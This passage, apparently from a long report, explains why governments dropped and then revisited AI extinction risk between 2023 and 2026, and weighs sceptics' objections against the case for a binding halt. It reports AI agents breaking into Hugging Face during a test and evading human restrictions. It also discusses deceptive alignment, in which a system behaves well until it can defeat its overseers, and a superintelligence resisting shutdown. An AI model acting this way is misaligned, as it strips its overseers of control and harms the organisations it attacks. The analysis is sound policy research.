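2. *Politicisation.* A person's view of the risk becomes a badge of party loyalty, as has happened with climate change in the United States.
3. *Information security.* Researchers stop sharing what they know because they think it is too dangerous to spread.
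4. *Association with science fiction.* The subject reminds people of entertaining films, so they take it less seriously than they should.

The fourth of the possible future problems that Critch and Krueger described had already begun. They thought sensational press reports had deterred some academics from the subject. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions articles illustrated with a robot from the Terminator films, and computer scientists who complained about obsessive coverage of "killer robots". In Paris, the French envoy dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", which meant she did not have to discuss the argument.

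Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, funds much of the research on extinction risk. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that this movement and the related rationality community shaped the debate, and that journalists should say so. The money pays for research that might not otherwise exist, but it also lets opponents present the concern as one movement's obsession.

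Extinction risk also suffered from a political dispute about other subjects. According to Kraus, some Republicans believed that "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because the term sometimes covers misinformation and diversity. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship". By September 2026, however, he was helping to negotiate a bipartisan AI safety bill.

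These associations made the subject easy to dismiss, but they explain less well why governments dismissed it when they did, because they were in place before the Statement and the Bletchley summit. The first Terminator film came out in 1984, and effective altruism's worst scandal came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, collapsed.

### Warnings that seemed to fail

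In the two years after the letter of March 2023, developers trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. The signatories of the letter and of the Statement had given no date for a disaster, so their warnings had not strictly failed, but the letter now looked like a false alarm to anyone who had read it as a prediction. A politician who had used up time and goodwill on the subject in 2023 had few results to point to by 2025.

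In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that attention had then shifted to AI's opportunities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his objection that "the technology itself doesn't care about what is fashionable". He believed the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

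The swing seems to have happened more among politicians and executives than among the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which the share of people worried about loss of control stayed at around 60 per cent. Few people had searched for "AI extinction" even after the Statement and Bletchley, so there was no surge of public interest that could later fade. The press also kept covering AI in general. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that AI stayed at around 10 per cent of coverage in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026.

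This explanation does not fit France well, which changed its position within months of the Statement, too soon for anyone to conclude that the warnings had failed. It explains the later return of interest in the subject much better. If people had stopped listening because nothing had happened, an incident should have made them listen again, and the Hugging Face attack did.

### What academics can measure and publish

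Researchers need results that reviewers will accept, and nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. In 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. They also noticed that researchers whose work bore on existential risk usually explained that work using smaller, more concrete problems. Someone studying how to switch off a misbehaving system, for example, can write about a factory robot and never mention superintelligence.

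*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. It notes that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. It proposes making governments responsible for finding the evidence.

Sceptics argue more simply that academics avoid the subject because the work on it is weak. A team led by Jascha Bareis reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented field with bold claims that authors often failed to support, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). But neglect could also be why the literature is weak, because a field that careful researchers avoid is unlikely to improve.

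In at least one discipline, academics discuss large-scale harm more than legislators do. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by American state committees with research on human-computer interaction and related subjects. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 57 per cent of the papers and 13 per cent of the committee reports, while misinformation came up about equally often in both. The first category mostly concerns misuse rather than loss of control, but the comparison doesn't suggest that legislators set the subject aside because academics had.

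Industry funding might also discourage academics who rely on a company for grants or computing power from calling for a halt to its main business. It gives them less reason to avoid discussing extinction risk, because the heads of leading AI companies had signed the Statement. Academic incentives change slowly, so they might explain why few researchers took up the subject, but hardly why governments took it up in 2023 and had dropped it by 2025.

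### What advocates chose to say

Some advocates stopped talking about extinction because they thought other arguments would work better. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggested this was because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommended campaigning on everyday harms to build support for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks.

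Others chose arguments about national security, or toned down what they told officials. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified at the June 2025 hearing on China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz praised much of his testimony but complained that Clark "constantly pulled back from the brink" and emphasised lesser concerns. Clark had reasons for caution, since a company that alarms legislators may lose their trust or invite rules it dislikes, but Mowshowitz thought it left Congress less informed than it should have been. Still, the hearing on China gave members who might never have attended one on extinction a chance to hear about loss of control.

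These examples date from after the Paris summit, so advocates may have changed their message because governments had already lost interest. The subject's return to political debate gives this explanation more support. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could cause human extinction. Anonymous sources cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) said his resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bipartisan bill that Cruz was negotiating with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune.

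Coxon had used the message that performed worst in the test. Senators may respond to different arguments than the public does, or a warning may carry more weight from someone who has just quit a job over it. He also spoke less than two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, which made him easier to believe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had already announced his bill on 3 September.

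### Who set the agenda

Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for the process by which some subjects come to seem important. The classic theory holds that news coverage influences what people think about more than what they conclude. If so, it matters whether politicians ever raised extinction risk themselves or only responded when others did.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024) studied this question in Sweden. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Of the 318 they found, they kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three Swedish-speaking academics, an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist, divided the articles among themselves and read them without the authors' names. They recorded whether each article's central argument concerned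 long-term risk (including hypothetical and existential dangers), short-term risk or no risk.

Eleven articles discussed long-term risk, 31 discussed short-term risk and 32 discussed neither. Academics working outside industry wrote eight of the eleven on long-term risk, while politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none. These academics were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers. One mathematician wrote four of the articles, and no computer scientist wrote any. After ChatGPT came out, articles on short-term risk increased much more than those on long-term risk.

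The sample is small, and in the paper's table the figures for the non-academic groups are off by an article or two. Each coder also judged a separate share of the articles, so another coder might have classified some of them differently. Still, the absence of politicians is striking, because the study covers the months when the subject was most prominent. If Sweden was typical, a few academics had put extinction risk on the agenda, but politicians had not committed to keeping it there.

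Newer work on parliaments also finds politicians more interested in using AI than in restraining it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to classify speeches about AI and work, drawn from more than 1.5 million speeches given in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Promoting or investing in AI made up 55.2 per cent of the policy responses that speakers mentioned, and regulation or restriction, a category that includes moratoria, made up 21.8 per cent. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after the researchers controlled for ideology, country and year. That fits the idea that responsibility for the economy makes politicians keener on AI.

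Priorities differ between countries, however. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates in four legislatures from 2014 to 2024. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. American legislators emphasised defence, those in Singapore emphasised economic innovation, and the European Parliament emphasised ethical governance.

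Newspapers also seem to have given extinction limited space. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. An earlier study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that coverage often treated AI's advance as inevitable. Readers who accept that view have little reason to support a pause. A more direct test would count mentions of extinction and loss of control in each parliament from 2023 to 2026. Chueri and Törnberg's collection covers the right years, but it is limited to AI and work.

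### Which causes fit the timing

| Rank | Cause | The fall, 2023–2025 | The return, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warnings with no visible disaster | Partial fit: France turned too early | Strong fit: an incident came first |
| 2 | Growth and national advantage | Strong fit, in France and then in Washington | Poor fit: the competition continued |
| 3 | Industry lobbying | Good fit in France and California | Partial fit: OpenAI asked for rules, but only after its own incident |
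| 4 | Advocates' choices | Weak fit: the examples come after Paris | Partial fit: a blunt warning moved some senators |
| 5 | Science fiction and effective altruism | Weak fit: both associations predate 2023 | Poor fit: neither had gone away |
| 6 | Academic incentives | Weak fit: they change slowly | Poor fit: nothing suggests that they changed |

The absence of a disaster ranks first because it helps to explain both why governments lost interest and why they returned to the subject. The desire for growth would rank first if the only question were why they lost interest. It explains France's early turn, and Trump's election then gave the US government the same motive. Between 2023 and 2025, ministers could choose growth over caution without having to explain away an attack by AI agents on a real company. That was harder after July 2026. This ranking is still a judgement based on one decline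 and one return, and more capable models might have revived the subject even without the attack.

The desire for growth and national advantage also helps explain why the return has been so limited. The reasons for wanting to stay ahead remained after the attack and the warnings that followed, so the White House accord set no limit on training.

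## The case that extinction risk deserves little attention

Most of the ministers who stopped talking about extinction risk between 2023 and 2025 never answered the argument for taking it seriously. Sceptical researchers have tried to, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think the argument diverts attention from people whom AI already harms. Yann LeCun doubts that current methods can lead to superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary safety measures to be enough. These critics also have different ties to industry. LeCun worked for more than a decade at Meta, the kind of company whose power worries Gebru.

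### Present harms and the power of companies

In a 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string likely words together without understanding the words. The four responded to the March 2023 pause letter with a statement arguing that AI's real harms come from what companies are doing now, such as taking people's data, exploiting workers and filling the internet with synthetic text and images that reproduce prejudice. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and disclose when material is machine-made.

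They object partly that warnings about powerful digital minds shift blame from the companies that choose to build and sell AI systems to the systems themselves. If hiring software rejects a woman because of her ethnicity, she has a complaint against the employer and the vendor, and speculation about what AI may one day want does not help her. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Gebru also questions the credibility of people who praised AI's potential and then began to warn about it.

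The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects further objections to the focus on extinction, along with replies. Critics say that people worried about extinction assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, draw poor analogies with nuclear weapons, and mostly belong to a wealthy, highly educated group that biased algorithms are unlikely to hurt. Those worried about extinction reply that their critics often use insults instead of arguments, and that fixing present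 harms while ignoring uncontrollable AI is like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues attribute much of this dispute to disagreement over how likely anyone is to build an AI system that people cannot control. Even if the two groups agreed on that probability, they could still disagree about where the money should go, because one gives priority to people who are already badly off and the other tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. The objections about motives matter less, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

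MacCarthy, who welcomed the Paris summit's change of subject, would drop only the idea of AI escaping human control. He takes seriously the danger that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and he wants public institutes to keep testing for it. In his account, policymakers were embarrassed to endorse the idea of AI escaping control but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety". He approved when Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, because he thought the new name matched its work on real risks. But the institute's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 was largely about control, so he can no longer cite its priorities to support his distinction between misuse and loss of control.

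### Doubts about the machines

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. They treat inventing new methods, turning them into useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own delays. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them.

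Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. Even if people cannot limit a system's intelligence, they can limit its power, for example by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and installing fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system would cause a catastrophe by following an order too literally, because a system with so little common sense would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who may build powerful models, because they fear such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

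Their point about adoption is persuasive for hospitals but much less so for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack began inside a test, so it didn't depend on anyone adopting them. And if deceptive alignment is possible, a badly aligned system might not fail early.

LeCun's doubts concern language models in particular. He argues that they lack a model of the physical world, cannot really plan, and learn only from text. A four-year-old, he says, has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest models get from writing. He has also argued that their mistakes accumulate. Suppose each word has a probability *e* of making an answer wrong, and later words cannot correct it. An answer of *n* words then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is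 1 per cent, a 100-word answer will be right about 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-word answer almost never.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that an answer can't recover from a mistake. That no longer holds, because current models find and correct many of their own mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept a joint operation going over three days. LeCun could still be right that language models will stop short of superintelligence, but that would only delay the danger, since he is trying to build more capable systems by other means, with safeguards written into their objectives.

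### Human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues looked for the arguments that sceptics use most often in the press, rewrote three of them as premises and conclusions, and rejected all three. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their replies deserve as much scrutiny as the sceptics' arguments.

They call the first the argument from human frailty, meaning people's ordinary limits, such as ignorance, carelessness and malice. It runs as follows.

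1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. People have other good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The fourth premise is the weakest. People may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most, and they can work on both takeover and carelessness. The first premise also has a problem, because several research teams could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combined their results. A defender could call the failure to coordinate another form of frailty, but then every technological accident would count as frailty and the premise would not distinguish AI from other technologies. Swoboda and colleagues add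 that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence, so it could not learn from its mistakes as it has with other technologies.

The argument is still useful for deciding where to start. Better-built tests might have prevented the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and building those tests would not have required a theory of superintelligence.

The argument from checkpoints for intervention accepts that a superintelligence might have hostile goals.

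1. Before it could threaten humanity, several things would have to happen. People would have to build it, give up control of the electricity and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
2. At each of these checkpoints, people could intervene.
3. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions along the way.

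The psychologist Steven Pinker's response to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them, as people depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that humans would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

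The second premise is the easiest to challenge. Swoboda and colleagues expect the later checkpoints to fail because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons and leave copies of itself on many machines. Their reply is strong if a system can do all these things, but a less capable one might fail at any of them. In July, for example, OpenAI was late to notice what its agents had done but could still contain them.

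The earliest checkpoint, deciding not to build the system, is more promising. But it works only if people recognise that a system is dangerous before they finish it and agree not to build it, and no company paused in response to the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Relying on this checkpoint is also a reason to pay more attention to extinction risk, because people won't refuse to build a system they have never considered dangerous.

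### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Gebru's complaint and *Nature*'s both depend on a causal claim, which Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

| Claimed effect of talk about existential risk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
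| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives do this in other industries too, and usually play risks down, as tobacco companies did |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | They also respond to present harms: Google withdrew an image generator after an outcry over inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk |

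The second premise is the weakest, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. Someone worried about extinction may come to support an audit that also catches bias. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total, according to a summary by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. They showed different groups headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried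 about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

These experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction claim, in which readers who learn about extinction risk stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But a participant can worry about both at once, whereas a legislator has a limited number of days in a session, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to research on AI takeover cannot give the same million to research on discrimination. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines rather than to years of coverage.

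There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues cite signs that public interest in AI ethics held up or grew in 2023 and that funders kept supporting organisations in the field, but nobody knows what those organisations would have received if extinction had never come up. The Paris summit offers a rough test, because its organisers sidelined extinction. If extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should then have received more attention, but the attention went to investment and adoption instead. One summit run by a government keen on growth cannot settle the matter. A better test would be to follow a fixed group of foundations or committees and see whether new work on extinction replaced older work or added to it.

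### A small chance of an enormous loss

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) objects to *Nature*'s editorial without claiming that the risk is large. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments apply the same rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is a much worse mistake.

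His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management put the chance of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per launch. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

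Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might end the species. He puts that rate at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 estimates of the risk, of which LeCun's is the lowest, at below 0.01 per cent. A risk of exactly 0.01 per cent would still be a thousand times Price's limit. A sceptic therefore has to be very confident to dismiss the subject, and Price thinks the editors of a general science journal could not have had the expertise to be that confident.

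The obvious objection to Price's principle is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should listen to people with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities such people give for AI are far from tiny. His principle shows that someone should investigate, but not how much to spend or whether developers should stop in the meantime. It also relies on a real body of expert concern, which some sceptics deny exists.

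### Whether the worry is a fringe view

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,321 answered a general question about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent.

AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Among the 1,489 people who answered across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

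Researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the least concerned quarter gave 1 per cent or less. He takes the figures as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust. That is fair, but sceptics can call the worry fringe only if there is a consensus against it.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent responded. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, which had a response rate of 15 per cent, and one reader objected that researchers with no interest in the risks might not have opened the survey. Selection can distort such figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median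 answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question before the event started.

Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk negligible, the about 760 respondents who gave a chance of at least 10 per cent would be nearly 4 per cent of everyone invited. That would be a small minority of the field, but a large number of published specialists. The bias may also run the other way because, according to the survey paper, the sample under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less.

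Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions seemed to him to come from an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at every task. His refusal also shows how response bias can arise, since the survey lost a sceptic. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that each respondent answered two of four differently worded questions, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. But all four came from the same questionnaire, so the similar medians don't fully answer his objection.

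Wording also affected other answers in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Since the answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years, the researchers' estimates of extinction risk are probably not precise either.

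Other studies get lower figures or ask about something else. In an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports, and the forecasters with the best records put it below half a per cent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models. Their answers are hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from what people had written.

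The sceptics have better evidence for their claim that few researchers put extinction first. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher can worry more about false information and still give extinction a 10 per cent chance.

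Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the argument. Severin Field, in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, yet 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Learning the argument might make people worry, or worry might lead people to learn it, and a single survey cannot show which. Either way, expertise in building AI does not guarantee that someone has considered the case for extinction risk and rejected it.

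### The sceptics since July 2026

Several specialists gave alarming estimates after the summer's incidents. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The head of a safety team at Anthropic put it above 10 per cent within a decade, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

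These people are not sceptics who changed their minds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* had already listed Christiano at 46 per cent in 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading laboratories, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave a figure of at least 10 per cent and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

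In September, LeCun was still arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). WPS News, a small news site, responded more directly to the incidents. In *AI Threats This Week* (2026), it accepted that agents can get around human restrictions but considered the much larger step to extinction unproven.

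A sceptic can hold that position consistently. Someone who agrees with Gebru can treat the Hugging Face attack as a present harm that a company is responsible for, and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can treat it as a security failure with known remedies. Sceptics will find it harder to maintain that AI systems do only what people tell them to, or that developers would notice at once if they didn't.

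Opinion among researchers in general may have shifted further toward slowing AI development. In the December 2024 survey, 34 per cent wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years and another 34 per cent wanted it to develop faster. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the rise.

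## The case for a binding halt

Some supporters of a halt are almost certain that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Others make the weaker claim that nobody should build one until scientists can show it would be safe. Both groups want governments to forbid building one, because they don't trust companies to stop on their own.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article for TIME that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He and Nate Soares explained their reasons at length in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence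 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

Supporters of a halt begin their argument with how models are trained. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the faulty line when it fails. The developers of a language model write only a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody can yet reliably read the model's aims from those numbers. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour during training, so developers cannot choose which of those goals the model ends up with.

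Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, since energy helped them survive and have children. Their descendants enjoy sweetness and invented sweeteners with almost no calories. An observer who knew only what selection favoured would have struggled to predict that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things as loosely connected to its training as sweeteners are to nutrition, and they think it very unlikely that those things would include people living well.

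Such a system could cause human extinction without hating anyone. It could have its own uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. People have wiped out other species without ill will by turning forests into farmland.

According to the book, developers who give a powerful AI system the wrong goals may not get a chance to correct them. Engineers normally learn from failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and later aircraft are safer. Developers can work this way while their AI systems are too weak to defeat them, because they can retrain a system that misbehaves. They could not retrain one that had already defeated them, so their methods would have to work the first time they were used on a system that powerful, after tests on weaker systems that could not have won.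 Testing the powerful system in advance would not show whether the methods had worked, because it might behave well until it could safely stop. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

Finally, nobody knows how capable a system has to be before failure becomes irreversible. A model might reach that level while helping to build its successor, before anyone outside the company has seen it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

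### Why a short or voluntary pause would not be enough

On these premises, a voluntary pause fails because the danger comes from whichever developer carries on. If nine companies stopped and the tenth built a superintelligence, it would make no difference that the other nine had stopped.

Senator Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models become too dangerous, and complains that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. This complaint was too harsh on OpenAI, which had already paused part of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic has since postponed a large training run. But each company decided for itself when to stop and start again, and a company can misjudge how dangerous its own models are.

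A short pause fails because making superhuman AI safe would take too long. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that it could take at least 30 years, about half the time researchers had needed to get from the first ideas about AI to that year's models. The figure is only a rough comparison, but if it is even close, six months would achieve almost nothing. Scott Alexander's surgical pause, which would start just before AI becomes dangerous, fails because nobody would know when to start it.

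Yudkowsky therefore called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted to cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap over time as training methods became more efficient. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at the risk of war. In the book, he and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that governments should outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI techniques. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement centred on controlling chips.

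These measures are extreme, but they follow from the premises. Someone who finds them unacceptable has to reject a premise or show that the measures would fail or cause a worse disaster.

### Cases that need less certainty

A person can support a halt without expecting extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new generation of models has a 2 per cent chance of including one that people cannot stop. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such model would be about 18 per cent. Someone who thinks the next model will probably be harmless might therefore still want a law to halt development.

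The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". It does not predict what would happen if someone built a superintelligence now. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which called for a fixed-period pause on all systems more powerful than GPT-4, the statement sets no fixed period and covers only superintelligence.

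The signatories had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Yoshua Bengio also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but they did not sign this one, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. American legislators soon used the text. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres, quotes both conditions for lifting the ban.

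The campaign group PauseAI has asked for something similar since 2023. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht that May, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and concluding that alignment research was falling behind. The group has protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, the Bletchley summit and OpenAI's headquarters, and it held protests in 13 countries before the Seoul summit.

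PauseAI proposes an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under its proposal, developers could train a powerful general system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The group calls this a temporary pause, but it would last at least until people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, so it could easily become a halt in practice.

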